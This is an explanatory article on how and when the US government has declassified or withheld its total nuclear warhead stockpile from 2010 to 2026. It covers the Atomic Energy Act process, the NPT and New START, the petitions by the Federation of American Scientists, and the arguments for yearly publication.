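# The US disclosure of its total nuclear stockpile, and whether governments could publish AI totals the same way

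## What the stockpile total counts and who decides whether it is secret

On May 3, 2010, the United States announced that its nuclear stockpile had held 5,113 warheads on September 30, 2009. No treaty required the announcement, and until then officials had kept secret the total for every year after 1961.

The United States has built nuclear weapons since 1945, and two departments share responsibility for them. The Department of Defense puts the weapons on missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Department of Energy, which inherited the work of the Atomic Energy Commission, makes, maintains and dismantles the warheads (the explosive devices). The figure of 5,113 is an aggregate, a single total published without the breakdown by type, place or readiness. Releasing it was unilateral transparency, meaning that a government publishes information about its own forces though no treaty requires it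 and no one has promised to do the same in return. The US government has published the yearly figure at some times since 2010 and refused at others, and the newest official figure is for September 2023.

### What 5,113 leaves out

*Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), the fact sheet that published the total, counts active and inactive warheads as part of the stockpile, but not retired or dismantled ones. Active warheads are those ready for use, those that must be ready for possible deployment at short notice, and some spares. They have their tritium bottles installed. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion, and it decays, so technicians have to keep replacing it. Inactive warheads are kept at a depot without their tritium bottles. A retired warhead has been removed from its missile or aircraft, no longer functions, and is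 waiting to be dismantled. A dismantled warhead has been reduced to its component parts.

Neither inactive nor retired warheads are ready for use. An Energy Department official explained the difference in the Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), and it is mostly one of upkeep. Technicians still inspect inactive warheads and cut up components from some of them as a test. The government also holds some inactive warheads in reserve in case a fault turns up elsewhere in the stockpile. Technicians do little for retired warheads beyond keeping them safe. The official compared a retired warhead to a car that nobody is preparing for a trip, so nobody bothers about the tires or the battery. Retired warheads are still intact, but returning one to the stockpile would take a great deal of work, and the total of 5,113 excludes them.

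The fact sheet put the number of retired warheads at "several thousand", and officials at the briefing said they were still considering whether to release the exact number. A reporter asked whether independent estimates of 8,000 to 9,000 for all warheads, including retired ones, were about right. The Energy official disputed those estimates. The Defense official then said that anyone who added several thousand to the stockpile figure of 5,113 could "pretty well calculate" the total.

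The yearly tables in the fact sheet let readers work out the minimum number of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Between September 2003 and September 2009 the stockpile fell from 10,027 warheads to 5,113, a drop of 4,914, while the Energy Department dismantled 2,288. The other 2,626 must have joined the queue for dismantlement, so it held at least that many by the end. Most of that growth came in fiscal year 2007, when the stockpile shrank by 2,144 and the department dismantled 545. A reader who saw only the drop in the stockpile would have thought that the United States had destroyed about four times as many warheads that year as it had. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the 1990s, describes retirement as "an accounting change". In fiscal year 1996 the stockpile even grew by 107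 while workers dismantled 1,064 warheads.

The total does not measure explosive power. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists both the number of warheads and their combined yield for the early Cold War. From 1960 to 1961, the number of warheads rose from 18,638 to 22,229, while their combined yield fell from about 20,500 megatons to about 10,900 (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT). In 2010, officials declined to divide the total of 5,113 warheads into active and inactive, name the types, or say how many American weapons were in Europe.

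### What the treaties required

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI obliges all parties, including these five, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The parties review the treaty at a conference normally held every five years, where states without nuclear weapons ask what the five have done about Article VI. One of the five can answer by citing a falling stockpile total. As early as the 1990s, US Energy Department officials wrote that retirement figures would show non-nuclear states that the United States "has acted responsibly". But the NPT does not require any party to publish a warhead count.

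New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set numerical limits on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and heavy bombers with which each country can strike the other. Each side could have up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The treaty took effect in February 2011, and in 2021 the two countries extended it by five years. On February 21, 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending implementation. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides observe the central limits for one more year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

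New START obliged each side to give the other far more than it gave the public. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes an extensive database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons under limit, with notifications when something changed and inspections to confirm what each side had declared. The public got totals. An Energy Department bulletin of June 2011, filed with the Department of Energy's *Declassification* (2005), cites Article VII of the treaty as the provision under which the aggregate numbers of deployed warheads were to be made public. It allows no further breakdown. The division was an old one. Under the earlier START treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* recounts, Washington and Moscow had kept their detailed exchange classified and published aggregates twice a year. (The Federation, FAS for short,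 is a research group that estimates nuclear arsenals and petitions for release of the US total.)

The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance published the first New START figures in June 2011, in *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). The Air & Space Forces Association's *START Counting* reported that the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521. The US figure is only about a third of the stockpile total of 5,113 because the treaty counted only warheads on deployed missiles and those that the counting rules assigned to deployed bombers. It left out inactive warheads, active warheads in storage, and all shorter-range weapons.

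Each party could choose to publish more about its own forces than those totals. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* noted this and urged both to do so. The treaty did not cover the size of the whole stockpile. The United States last published its New START totals in May 2023, three months after the Russian suspension, and the duty to publish them ended with the treaty.

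### Formerly Restricted Data

Section 142 of the US Atomic Energy Act governs whether the stockpile total becomes public, since no treaty does. The Energy Department now has the role that the section assigns to "the Commission".

Under the Act, all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons count as Restricted Data unless officials have declassified them or moved them to another category. The Energy and Defense Departments move information, such as the number of weapons, into a category called Formerly Restricted Data if they jointly find that the information relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the safeguards for ordinary defense secrets will protect it adequately. The name is misleading because the information is still classified.

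The government also may not pass Formerly Restricted Data to another country except under a formal agreement for cooperation, the kind Washington makes with allies. In arms control, the simplest way to tell a rival a number is therefore to declassify it for everyone. In April 2005 the Defense Department wanted to give Russian officials an updated count of deployed strategic warheads to report progress under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, so it asked the Energy Department to agree to declassify the total. The Energy Department agreed. Russia learned the 2010 stockpile figures at the same time as the public.

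Both departments must agree that publication is safe before they release Formerly Restricted Data. For most Restricted Data, the Act's test is whether publication would pose an "undue risk" to the common defense and security, while for data on military use it is whether publication would pose an "unreasonable risk". Officials do not seem to distinguish between the two phrases. The Department of Energy's *Declassification Determination* for the stockpile of September 30, 2015 cites the clause on military-use data but uses the phrase "undue risk". The document is a single page, with signature blocks for an associate under secretary of energy and a deputy assistant secretary of defense.

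The eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* gives the current text of the federal regulations that list what these officials must consider. They must ask whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would cast doubt on the whole system, whether it would help someone devise countermeasures, develop a nuclear weapon or plan a terrorist attack, and how its release would affect foreign relations. They also consider how release would benefit public discussion and education. The regulations assign no weights to these considerations, so two careful officials could reach opposite answers about the same total. Nobody may keep information classified to prevent embarrassment or conceal inefficiency. For the stockpile total, however, the starting presumptions lean toward secrecy. Officials presume that the Energy Department's overall inventories of bomb material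 are unclassified, but only where those inventories do not reveal the size of the stockpile.

Most ordinary national-security information is classified under an executive order and can be declassified automatically after a set period. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a revision of the regulations, repeats that documents containing Formerly Restricted Data are never declassified automatically. The stockpile also has a new total every September, and the determination for 2015 covered only that September's total. If the two departments do nothing in a given year, that year's total stays secret without anyone having to refuse to release it.

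Anyone, including people outside the government, may propose that a particular piece of Formerly Restricted Data be declassified. Older accounts cite this rule as 10 CFR 1045.20, but a 2018 revision that took effect in January 2019 moved it to 10 CFR 1045.105. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information, and it may include a reason. The Energy Department's Office of Classification then takes it up with the Defense Department. The Federation of American Scientists has used the procedure repeatedly to ask for the current stockpile total. The office's director replied to one of these requests, "We have formally sent this [request] over to the DoD for their consideration." The rule sets no deadline for an answer, whereas a person with a security clearance who challenges a classification internally is due an initial response within 60 days.

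A release needs the approval of both departments, so either can block it. If they disagree, the Act's only remedy is for the President to decide. Someone would first have to consider the release of a single number important enough to take the dispute to the White House.

### The disclosures of the 1990s

The two departments had long disagreed about the total before 2010. During the Cold War they released small amounts of information. By 1981 the government had declassified the figures for 1945 to 1948, when the arsenal grew from 2 weapons to 50. In 1982 it allowed officials to describe later trends as percentages, or on a graph with no scale on the vertical axis, and to say that the stockpile contained "a few tens of thousands" of weapons.

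In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Energy Department proposed to declassify the stockpile numbers and the Defense Department refused, according to a chronology in the Energy Department's *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (2000). That same year General Colin Powell, then the country's senior military officer, released what the chronology calls "notional" stockpile numbers, which the Energy Department had not declassified. In October 1992, Congress added a clause to section 142 that let the President publish stockpile data if the United States and the former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States reached a reciprocal agreement to do so. Congress removed the clause in October 1994.

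By then the departments had made a partial release of their own that did not depend on reciprocity. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary under President Clinton, had begun a declassification campaign she called the Openness Initiative, and on June 27, 1994 she announced a batch that included stockpile data. Critics accused her of "unilateral and wholesale" declassifying. Brookings' *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data* replied that the Defense Department had cooperated and approved, as the law required for much of this material.

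At the 2010 briefing, the Pentagon said that earlier disclosures of the total had stopped at 1961, whereas FAS has spoken of data through 1994. The Department of Energy's list of declassification decisions explains the difference. Entry 94-12 released annual warhead totals only through 1961, and that column of the accompanying table is blank from 1962 onward. The data that run to 1994 are combined megatonnage and the numbers of weapons dismantled since 1980. The entry also covers retirements from 1945 to 1989. The 2010 fact sheet wrongly dates the release of the pre-1962 totals to December 1993. The number 94-12 means the twelfth action of 1994, and the table includes dismantlements up to April of that year.

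The Department of Energy explained that it released totals only through 1961 because some weapon types introduced in 1962 or later were still in service, and any past total that included such types, even in part, would stay classified. It also published the number of warheads built each year only for types it had fully retired. Otherwise, a reader could have worked out the secret totals by starting with the 1961 total, adding each year's production and subtracting each year's retirements. With the published figures, this method gives about 8,700 warheads for 1989. The true number, which the government released in 2010, was 22,217. The calculation falls short because the production figures omitted every warhead of a type still in service, and some of the listed retirements were of weapons withdrawn only for conversion or modification.

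The departments had also agreed in 1994 that they could disclose further totals one year after the relevant weapons were retired. In 1998 the Energy Department proposed extending the series by three years, to 1964, but the Defense Department refused. The chronology records no appeal to the President in either 1992 or 1998.

In May 2000 Eugene Habiger, a retired Air Force officer who ran security at the Energy Department, wrote to his counterpart at the Pentagon about "a disconnect" between the two departments. He wrote that the Energy Department considered the stockpile information unclassified "in a macro sense", while the Defense Department had historically held that it was classified. Habiger asked for the release of all past, present and future totals, and a breakdown by purpose, delivery system, and active or inactive status. His proposal excluded locations and specific weapon types.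 In its chronology, the Energy Department predicted that the Pentagon would convene a working group and ask for more time.

Ten years later, 1961 was still the latest year with a public total. According to a list of declassification decisions kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the government declassified the totals through 2009 on April 30, 2010, three days before it announced them.

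## What was released, refused and released again, 2010 to 2026

The US government published new stockpile totals on eight occasions from May 2010 to December 2026. In nine of those seventeen calendar years it published none. It released nothing new in 2011, 2012 or 2013, then published the totals for 2010, 2011 and 2012 together in April 2014. Accounts of the early years often make disclosure sound more regular than it was. *United States nuclear weapons 2022*, an edition of the Nuclear Notebook, a survey of arsenals by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), dates the period of disclosure to 2010–2018. *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*, also from FAS, credits the Obama administration with "annual numbers". The mistake probably arises because an official total now exists for every September from 2009 to 2017.

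The totals in this table come from government fact sheets because secondary sources differ on some figures. The latest fact sheet is the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, published in July 2024.

| Decision | Administration | Outcome | Total as of | Reason or occasion given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2010 (announced May 3) | Obama | Released 5,113 and yearly totals back to 1962 | September 2009 | Nonproliferation and future arms control |
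| Mid-2013 (reported July 1) | Obama | Refused | 2013 | Classified under the Atomic Energy Act |
| June 17, 2013 | Obama | Declassified four totals, apparently without publishing them | September 2010, 2011 and 2012; May 2013 | No "undue risk" |
| March 24, 2014 (announced April 29) | Obama | Released 4,804 and the totals for 2010–2012 | September 2013 | Nonproliferation, NPT commitments, further reductions |
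| December 30, 2014 | Obama | Refused automatic yearly release | All later years | None |
| April 10, 2015 (announced later that month) | Obama | Released 4,717, and about 2,500 retired warheads | September 2014 | Speech to the NPT review conference |
| March 13, 2016 | Obama | Released 4,571 | September 2015 | No "undue risk" |
| January 10, 2017 | Obama | Released 4,018 | September 2016 | Announcement by Vice President Biden |
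| March 13, 2018 | Trump | Released 3,822 | September 2017 | FAS petition |
| April 5, 2019 (date of letter) | Trump | Refused | September 2018 | None |
| November 12, 2020 | Trump | Refused | September 2020 | None |
| October 4, 2021 (published October 5) | Biden | Released 3,750 and the totals for 2018 and 2019 | September 2020 | Nonproliferation, disarmament, NPT commitments |
| August 2022 | Biden | Gave a percentage in place of the total | September 2021 | None |
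| Spring 2023 (two refusals, one on June 6) | Biden | Refused | September 2021 and 2022 | None |
| February 2024 | Biden | Refused | September 2023 | None |
| July 2024 | Biden | Released 3,748 and the totals for 2021 and 2022 | September 2023 | Nonproliferation, disarmament, NPT commitments |

### How the 2010 total came out

The Strategic Posture Commission, a panel led by the former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger, had recommended that the government look at declassifying stockpile data. The Obama administration took up the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review, a study of what nuclear weapons the country needs and what it would use them for. At the Department of Defense briefing on May 3, 2010, an official said the review team had looked from the outset for places to increase transparency. The team assumed that information should be open unless there was a compelling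 security reason to keep it secret.

The administration published the review in April without the number. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher who had attended many of the officials' meetings with outsiders, wrote that month in Arms Control Wonk's *Grading the NPR* (2010) that Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had "succeeded in killing" the proposal at the last minute. Blair reportedly objected that would-be nuclear states might learn something about bomb material from the number. According to Lewis, virtually everyone else favored release, including Thomas D'Agostino, who headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the warheads. Lewis graded the review "Incomplete" on transparency and pointed out that the government could still publish the number separately, ideally before May.

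*U.S. is expected to reveal size of nuclear stockpile* (Sheridan and Pincus, 2010), in the Washington Post, gave much the same account, citing unnamed officials. It reported that factions had argued for months and that intelligence officials' objections had kept the number out of the review. Officials in the Energy and State Departments wanted the number released because it would prove how far the United States had cut its Cold War arsenal. One senior official said the law allowed declassification only if release would clearly not lead to further proliferation. That test is stricter than the "unreasonable risk" test in the Atomic Energy Act, and it gave the intelligence agencies' view of the proliferation risk a great deal of weight.

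A reporter at the May 3 briefing asked whether the Pentagon had needed to overcome resistance from those agencies. The Defense official said no, and described a problem with the review team's questions, which the team had at first put "at a relatively broad level". When interim answers came back on what the official called Question A, the team would ask about "Question A Prime or Question B". After the review was finished, the team went back to concentrate on the data that were really sensitive, until it had very high confidence that release posed no proliferation risk. The official gave no example of a question. The wording mattered because an analyst can hardly rule out that stockpile data could ever help a bomb-maker, but may well be able to rule it out for one total with no types or materials attached. The two accounts can both be true. Blair may have objected to an answer that the agencies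 had given to a broad question, and the narrower questions may have allowed them to withdraw the objection.

The same official attributed the timing to the Posture Review and the extra weeks of checking, and called the coincidence with the NPT review conference "fortuitous". The Post's account makes the timing look more deliberate. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton was due to address the conference when it opened on May 3, after Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. US officials feared that Ahmadinejad would use demands on the nuclear powers to distract from Iran's own program. The previous review conference, in 2005, had collapsed, with many countries accusing the Bush administration of shirking disarmament. The Obama administration therefore wanted what the Post called a "dramatic announcement".

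The State Department had already announced on April 27 that the United States had 1,968 operationally deployed warheads. Collina's *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels* presents both that release and the stockpile figure as part of an effort to show progress at the conference. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials declassify nuclear stockpile details to promote transparency*, Clinton's speech also cited New START and the review's decision against developing new nuclear weapons. The two departments declassified the total on the Friday before the conference opened, but the Post's story the next day still quoted a senior official as saying that nobody had made a final decision. The long intelligence review probably explains why the number was not released in April, and the conference probably explains why it came out that Monday.

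### Four years without a new total

The Defense official had told reporters that the United States hoped to offer "a model" for others to follow, but it released no new total the next year. Officials told FAS that the 2010 disclosure had been a one-time decision, according to *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*, an early 2013 article by Hans Kristensen, who leads the group's work on estimating arsenals. In the meantime, officials gave round figures for the stockpile. In March 2011 the national security adviser put it at "approximately 5,000 warheads", according to Kristensen and Norris (2012) in *Nuclear Notebook*.

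Rounded figures could mislead even specialists. Early in 2013 Donald Cook, who ran the NNSA's weapons programs, told a conference that the stockpile was a bit under 5,000 warheads, about 87 percent below its 1967 peak of 31,255. Kristensen noticed that these figures conflicted, since a cut of 87 percent leaves 4,063. Cook corrected the percentage to "approximately 85%", which leaves about 4,688, and Kristensen concluded that the United States had quietly retired nearly 500 warheads since 2009. The official totals, published a year later, show that the stockpile had fallen since 2009 by only 232 warheads as of September 2012 and 309 as of September 2013. One percentage point of the 1967 peak is about 313 warheads, so the rounding was about as large as the whole reduction.

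The first outright refusal that FAS reported came in 2013. The group had asked the Pentagon for the current size of the stockpile under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records. The Pentagon replied that the number was exempt because it was classified under the Atomic Energy Act. Secrecy News' *Pentagon Reverts to Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2013) reported this on July 1. FAS appealed, quoting the Defense official's remarks of May 2010. The day before, Aftergood (2013) had also petitioned the Energy Department to release the totals for 2010 through 2013. Steven Aftergood, who ran the group's Project on Government Secrecy, wrote nearly all of the petitions that followed.

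By the time the refusal was reported, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon had already agreed to declassify most of what Aftergood was asking for. Their determination covers the totals for September 2010, 2011 and 2012, and another for May 31, 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* dates it to June 17, 2013, two weeks before the report. Secrecy News did not give the date of the Pentagon's reply, so the refusal may have come before the determination. The departments do not seem to have told anyone about the decision, and the declassified September totals apparently stayed out of public view for another ten months. The later fact sheets list only September figures, so they omit the May 2013 total.

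On April 29, 2014, the government published a total of 4,804 warheads for September 2013, along with the missing totals for the three previous years, which were 5,066, 4,897 and 4,881. The U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) describes the release as an update of the one in May 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, announced the number in New York at a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review conference. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted her as giving 4,804 for "the active U.S. arsenal". That description is wrong because the figure includes inactive warheads. Kristensen wrote in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that the release ended "a transparency hiatus of four years".

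### One request for each year

Four weeks later, on May 27, the Federation of American Scientists (2014) wrote to the departments to try to make the releases routine. It asked them to declassify the total for the end of every fiscal year, past and future, in a single decision.

The request went to the Formerly Restricted Data Declassification Working Group, where officials of the two departments consider such proposals. Seven months later, in an answer dated December 30, 2014, the group wrote that it "cannot agree to your request at this time". Anyone who wanted a total later than September 2013 would have to request the previous fiscal year's figure, one year at a time, and the group would not consider requests for future years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified* (2015) reported the decision and said that the Federation had immediately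 requested the 2014 figure.

That request shows how the arrangement worked when it went well. Aftergood emailed it on January 6, 2015, and it reached the working group on January 9. The departments declassified the number on April 10, and Secretary of State John Kerry announced it later that month at the NPT review conference in New York. The Department of Energy (2015) formally answered Aftergood on June 4.

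Kerry gave the total as 4,717. He also disclosed that approximately 2,500 retired warheads were waiting for dismantlement in September 2014, a number that officials had been considering whether to release since the briefing of May 2010. He promised to dismantle them 20 percent faster. Kristensen (2015), in *Obama Administration Releases New Nuclear Warhead Numbers*, thought the count of retired warheads was the most important part of the speech because it countered rumors of a secret reserve. He had not expected any figures. A few weeks earlier, White House officials had said privately that there would be none. Another official later told him that the administration had always planned to release some but had cleared them late.

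The departments declassified the next figure on March 13, 2016, putting the stockpile at 4,571 warheads in September 2015. They also disclosed that only 109 warheads had been dismantled in the fiscal year, the fewest since President Obama took office. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified*, Kristensen used the data to argue that Obama had cut the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War. The departments declassified the September 2016 total on January 10, 2017, ten days before Obama left office, and Vice President Joe Biden announced it that month. *United States nuclear forces 2018* (2018), another edition of the Nuclear Notebook, reports that Biden gave the figure as 4,018. The stockpile had shrunk by 553 warheads in a year, the largest drop since 2007.

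Nobody outside the government knew whether the Trump administration would continue the disclosures. In October 2017 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a small research group, petitioned for that year's total. On March 13, 2018, the departments declassified the total, 3,822 warheads, and reported that 354 had been dismantled in 2017. "Your request was the original driver for the declassification," Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Classification, told the group. He apologized for the delay and added that "in the end the process does work". FAS's *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified* concluded that a release often needs outside prompting.

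### The refusals of 2019 and 2020

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) petitioned for the September 2018 total on October 1, 2018. In a letter that UPI (2019) dates to April 5, 2019, Weston-Dawkes replied that officials had determined that the information "cannot be declassified at this time". He gave no reason. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*, reported that the Defense Department had objected to release and the Energy Department had not. The departments had split in the same way in 1992 and 1998. An Energy official had complained to FAS (2010) that the department was blamed for other agencies' vetoes.

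None of the people who made the decision would explain it, but another official told Aftergood that the main purpose of publishing had been to set an example, which other countries had not followed. "Stockpile declassification has not led to greater openness by Russia," the official said, adding that the Pentagon would now want more openness from China as well. Aftergood also asked whether new American weapons programs had made the Pentagon more secretive. The official doubted it, and thought such programs gave the government a reason to make its direction clear. This is the closest thing to an official reason for any refusal after 2013, but it comes from one unnamed person who may not have known what the working group discussed.

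In the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, Kristensen could only guess at the motives for withholding the total. Officials who had always disliked the policy might have taken their chance to reverse it, or the administration might have opposed anything that Obama had begun. The Pentagon might have returned to Cold War habits as it prepared for competition with Russia and China. He also raised the possibility that the stockpile was secretly growing, but said he did not believe it. Later figures supported him for the year in question, since the total that the Pentagon withheld in April 2019 was 3,785 warheads, 37 fewer than the one it had released the year before.

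On September 30, 2020, the last day of the fiscal year, FAS again asked for the total as of that day. Aftergood argued in the petition that the reasons for the earlier releases still held and that "ambiguity is not helpful to anyone in this context". The working group received the petition on October 15 and denied it on November 12, nine days after the election that Trump lost. The Department of Energy (2020) wrote to Aftergood on November 23 that the information "cannot be declassified at this time", repeating the previous year's reply almost word for word and not responding to any of his arguments.

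FAS and others have since described three years of refusals under Trump. Three totals, for September 2018, 2019 and 2020, were unpublished when he left office, but FAS's own accounts record only two refusals, in 2019 and 2020.

### Release and refusal under Biden

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) petitioned the new administration on March 3, 2021. The petition quoted President Biden's instruction to agencies a month earlier to follow "the highest standards of transparency", according to the federation's *FAS Presses for Release of Nuclear Stockpile Data* (2021). The Energy Department forwarded the petition to the working group the next day.

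Pressure from the White House seems to have been decisive. Prospero (2021), a letter to Aftergood from the acting director of the Office of Classification, describes what happened. On June 9 a committee of deputies at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, took up the matter. Another committee settled it on June 23, and the Pentagon was then asked to declassify the figures through 2020. The two departments did so on October 4, more than three months later. The letter does not show whether the FAS petition had prompted the committees, but it does show that officials around the President could get the Pentagon to act without a formal presidential ruling.

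Defense Daily's *U.S. Warhead Stockpile at 3,750, State, NNSA Say* reported that the State Department and the NNSA published the figures on October 5, 2021, after Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at an event alongside a meeting of the United Nations' disarmament committee. The stockpile held 3,750 warheads in September 2020. Some later reports get this number wrong. ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024), for example, gives the figure released in October 2021 as 3,713, which is the total for September 2021 that the government did not release until 2024.

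The new data also showed that the stockpile had grown from 3,785 warheads in September 2018 to 3,805 in September 2019. The government did not explain the increase. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* said the reason was not yet known, but might be the production of a new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles or the return of some retired warheads to the stockpile.

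The restored policy lasted for one release. Observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the September 2021 total at the NPT review conference in August 2022, but he gave a percentage reduction since 1967 instead. The percentage could not show whether the stockpile was growing or shrinking, because every total from September 2017 to September 2023 is about 88 percent below the 1967 peak. The withheld total was 3,713, lower than any other year-end total from 1962 to 2023, so releasing it would have helped the American case at the conference.

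It is not known why Blinken left it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* suggested that the decision was "probably a reaction" to Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February, but this is an inference from the timing that no official has confirmed. The same administration published a total in July 2024, while the war continued.

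The US government then twice refused requests from Aftergood, who had by then left his post at FAS, in the spring of 2023. In May, between the two refusals, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima issued a statement welcoming American, French and British openness about "the objective size of their nuclear arsenal". The second refusal came on June 6, the same day that US ambassador Bruce Turner spoke at a session on nuclear transparency at the Conference on Disarmament, an international negotiating forum in Geneva. The latest stockpile figure he could offer was for September 2020.

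In February 2024 the departments refused to release the total for September 2023. Their refusal letter had one new sentence, a promise to tell the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) if they later changed their minds. FAS wrote directly to President Biden in March, and in July the NNSA published the number on its website. FAS's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* described the release as vindication. The government has not explained what changed between February and July, or whether the letter to the President had any effect.

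The July 2024 fact sheet gave the stockpile as 3,713 warheads in September 2021, 3,768 a year later and 3,748 in September 2023. FAS attributed these small changes to warheads going in and out of the stockpile for maintenance, not to any decision to grow or shrink it. The NNSA first published the figures with an incorrect chart, which it later replaced. Kristensen told The War Zone (*Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed*) that the chart left out a drop of 1,096 warheads between 2012 and 2018 and so made the current stockpile look larger than it was. The fact sheet's table of yearly totals shows the drop.

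The figures on retired warheads are harder to reconcile. The government put the number waiting for dismantlement at about 2,500 in September 2014 and about 2,000 in September 2020. This fits the published data for the years between, when the stockpile fell by 967 and workers dismantled 1,432 warheads. From 2020 to 2023 the stockpile fell by 2 and workers dismantled another 405, which should have left roughly 1,600, but the fact sheet still gives "approximately 2,000". The government may have rounded to the nearest thousand, or warheads may have moved in ways the yearly totals do not show.

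The release also showed how much dismantlement had slowed. Workers dismantled 69 warheads in fiscal year 2023, the fewest in any year since at least 1994. Yet the Energy Department had reported that Pantex, the Texas plant that takes warheads apart, surpassed its dismantlement goals for that year, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), an edition of the Nuclear Notebook. Pantex could have dismantled so few warheads and still surpassed its goals if those goals were low.

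### The position in December 2026

The newest official total is still the one for September 2023. On May 1, 2026, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, addressed the NPT review conference in New York but did not announce a new figure. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) said the United States had been open about its stockpile "including as recently as September 2023". The wording is loose, since September 2023 is the date of the count, which the government published ten months later. Yeaw cited the disclosure as evidence that the United States takes Article VI seriously, and said that it had presented the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states with proposals on transparency.

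No newer total appears to have been released by December 2026, so the figures for September 2024, 2025 and 2026 are missing, and the second Trump administration has not published one. No newer petition or refusal has come to light. The gap is not yet unusual. The September 2023 figure is now a little over three years old, whereas the September 2009 figure was more than four and a half years old when the government replaced it, the September 2017 figure was four years old, and the September 2020 figure was nearly four.

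## Three positions: publish regularly, keep the total secret, or trade it

People who disagree about the missing totals mostly hold one of three positions. Some want the government to publish the total every year, whatever other countries do. Some want to keep it secret. Others would release it only in exchange for Russian and Chinese figures. Supporters of publication have given their reasons in briefings, fact sheets, speeches and petitions since 2010, while the officials who blocked releases have explained almost nothing. Much of the case for secrecy therefore has to come from newspaper opinion pieces and deterrence scholars, some of whom lean toward openness themselves.

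### Reasons to publish every year

Officials have most often defended publication by pointing to the NPT. At the 2010 review conference, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered the new total to anyone who doubted that the United States would do its part on disarmament. "This is our record, these are our commitments," she said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The White House meant the release to let the world measure whether President Obama kept his promises, according to a New York Times story summarized in Ploughshares' *NPT Review Conference Day One* (2010). *Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes states without nuclear weapons as persistent advocates of transparency. US officials also hoped the release would help them win over Iran's friends and allies in the dispute about its nuclear program, according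 to CBS News' *Once-Secret Nuke Info*.

This argument was much stronger in 2010, when Clinton could point to a 75 percent fall in the stockpile since 1989. Between September 2017 and September 2023 the stockpile fell by only 74 warheads, or about 2 percent, and it grew in two of those six years. A diplomat who cites the total as proof of disarmament will sometimes have to explain an increase.

The Pentagon also had in mind the treaty it hoped to negotiate after New START. At the Department of Defense briefing in May 2010, an official said the next reductions should cover long-range and shorter-range weapons, both deployed and in storage, "in other words, in the stockpile". In *Stockpile declarations*, a chapter on how states might exchange warhead counts, Fetter (2003) had explained why stored warheads mattered. The START treaties limited deployed strategic warheads but not reserves, so each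 side could fear that the other would exceed the limits by loading stored warheads onto missiles and bombers it already had. Negotiators can hardly limit stored warheads until each side has declared how many it has. The Biden administration gave the same reason in 2021, in a statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, when it wrote of addressing "all types of nuclear weapons, including deployed and nondeployed". New START expired in February 2026 without a successor of that kind, so the published totals have not yet served this purpose.

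Supporters also say that an official figure stops rumors. "Nuclear transparency is not just about pleasing the arms controllers," Hans Kristensen wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Transparency and the Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan*, arguing that it also dispels misunderstandings about American policy. In July 2024 the federation said that the stockpile figures show the United States is not secretly building up, and that the dismantlement figures show it is taking retired warheads apart instead of keeping them in reserve.

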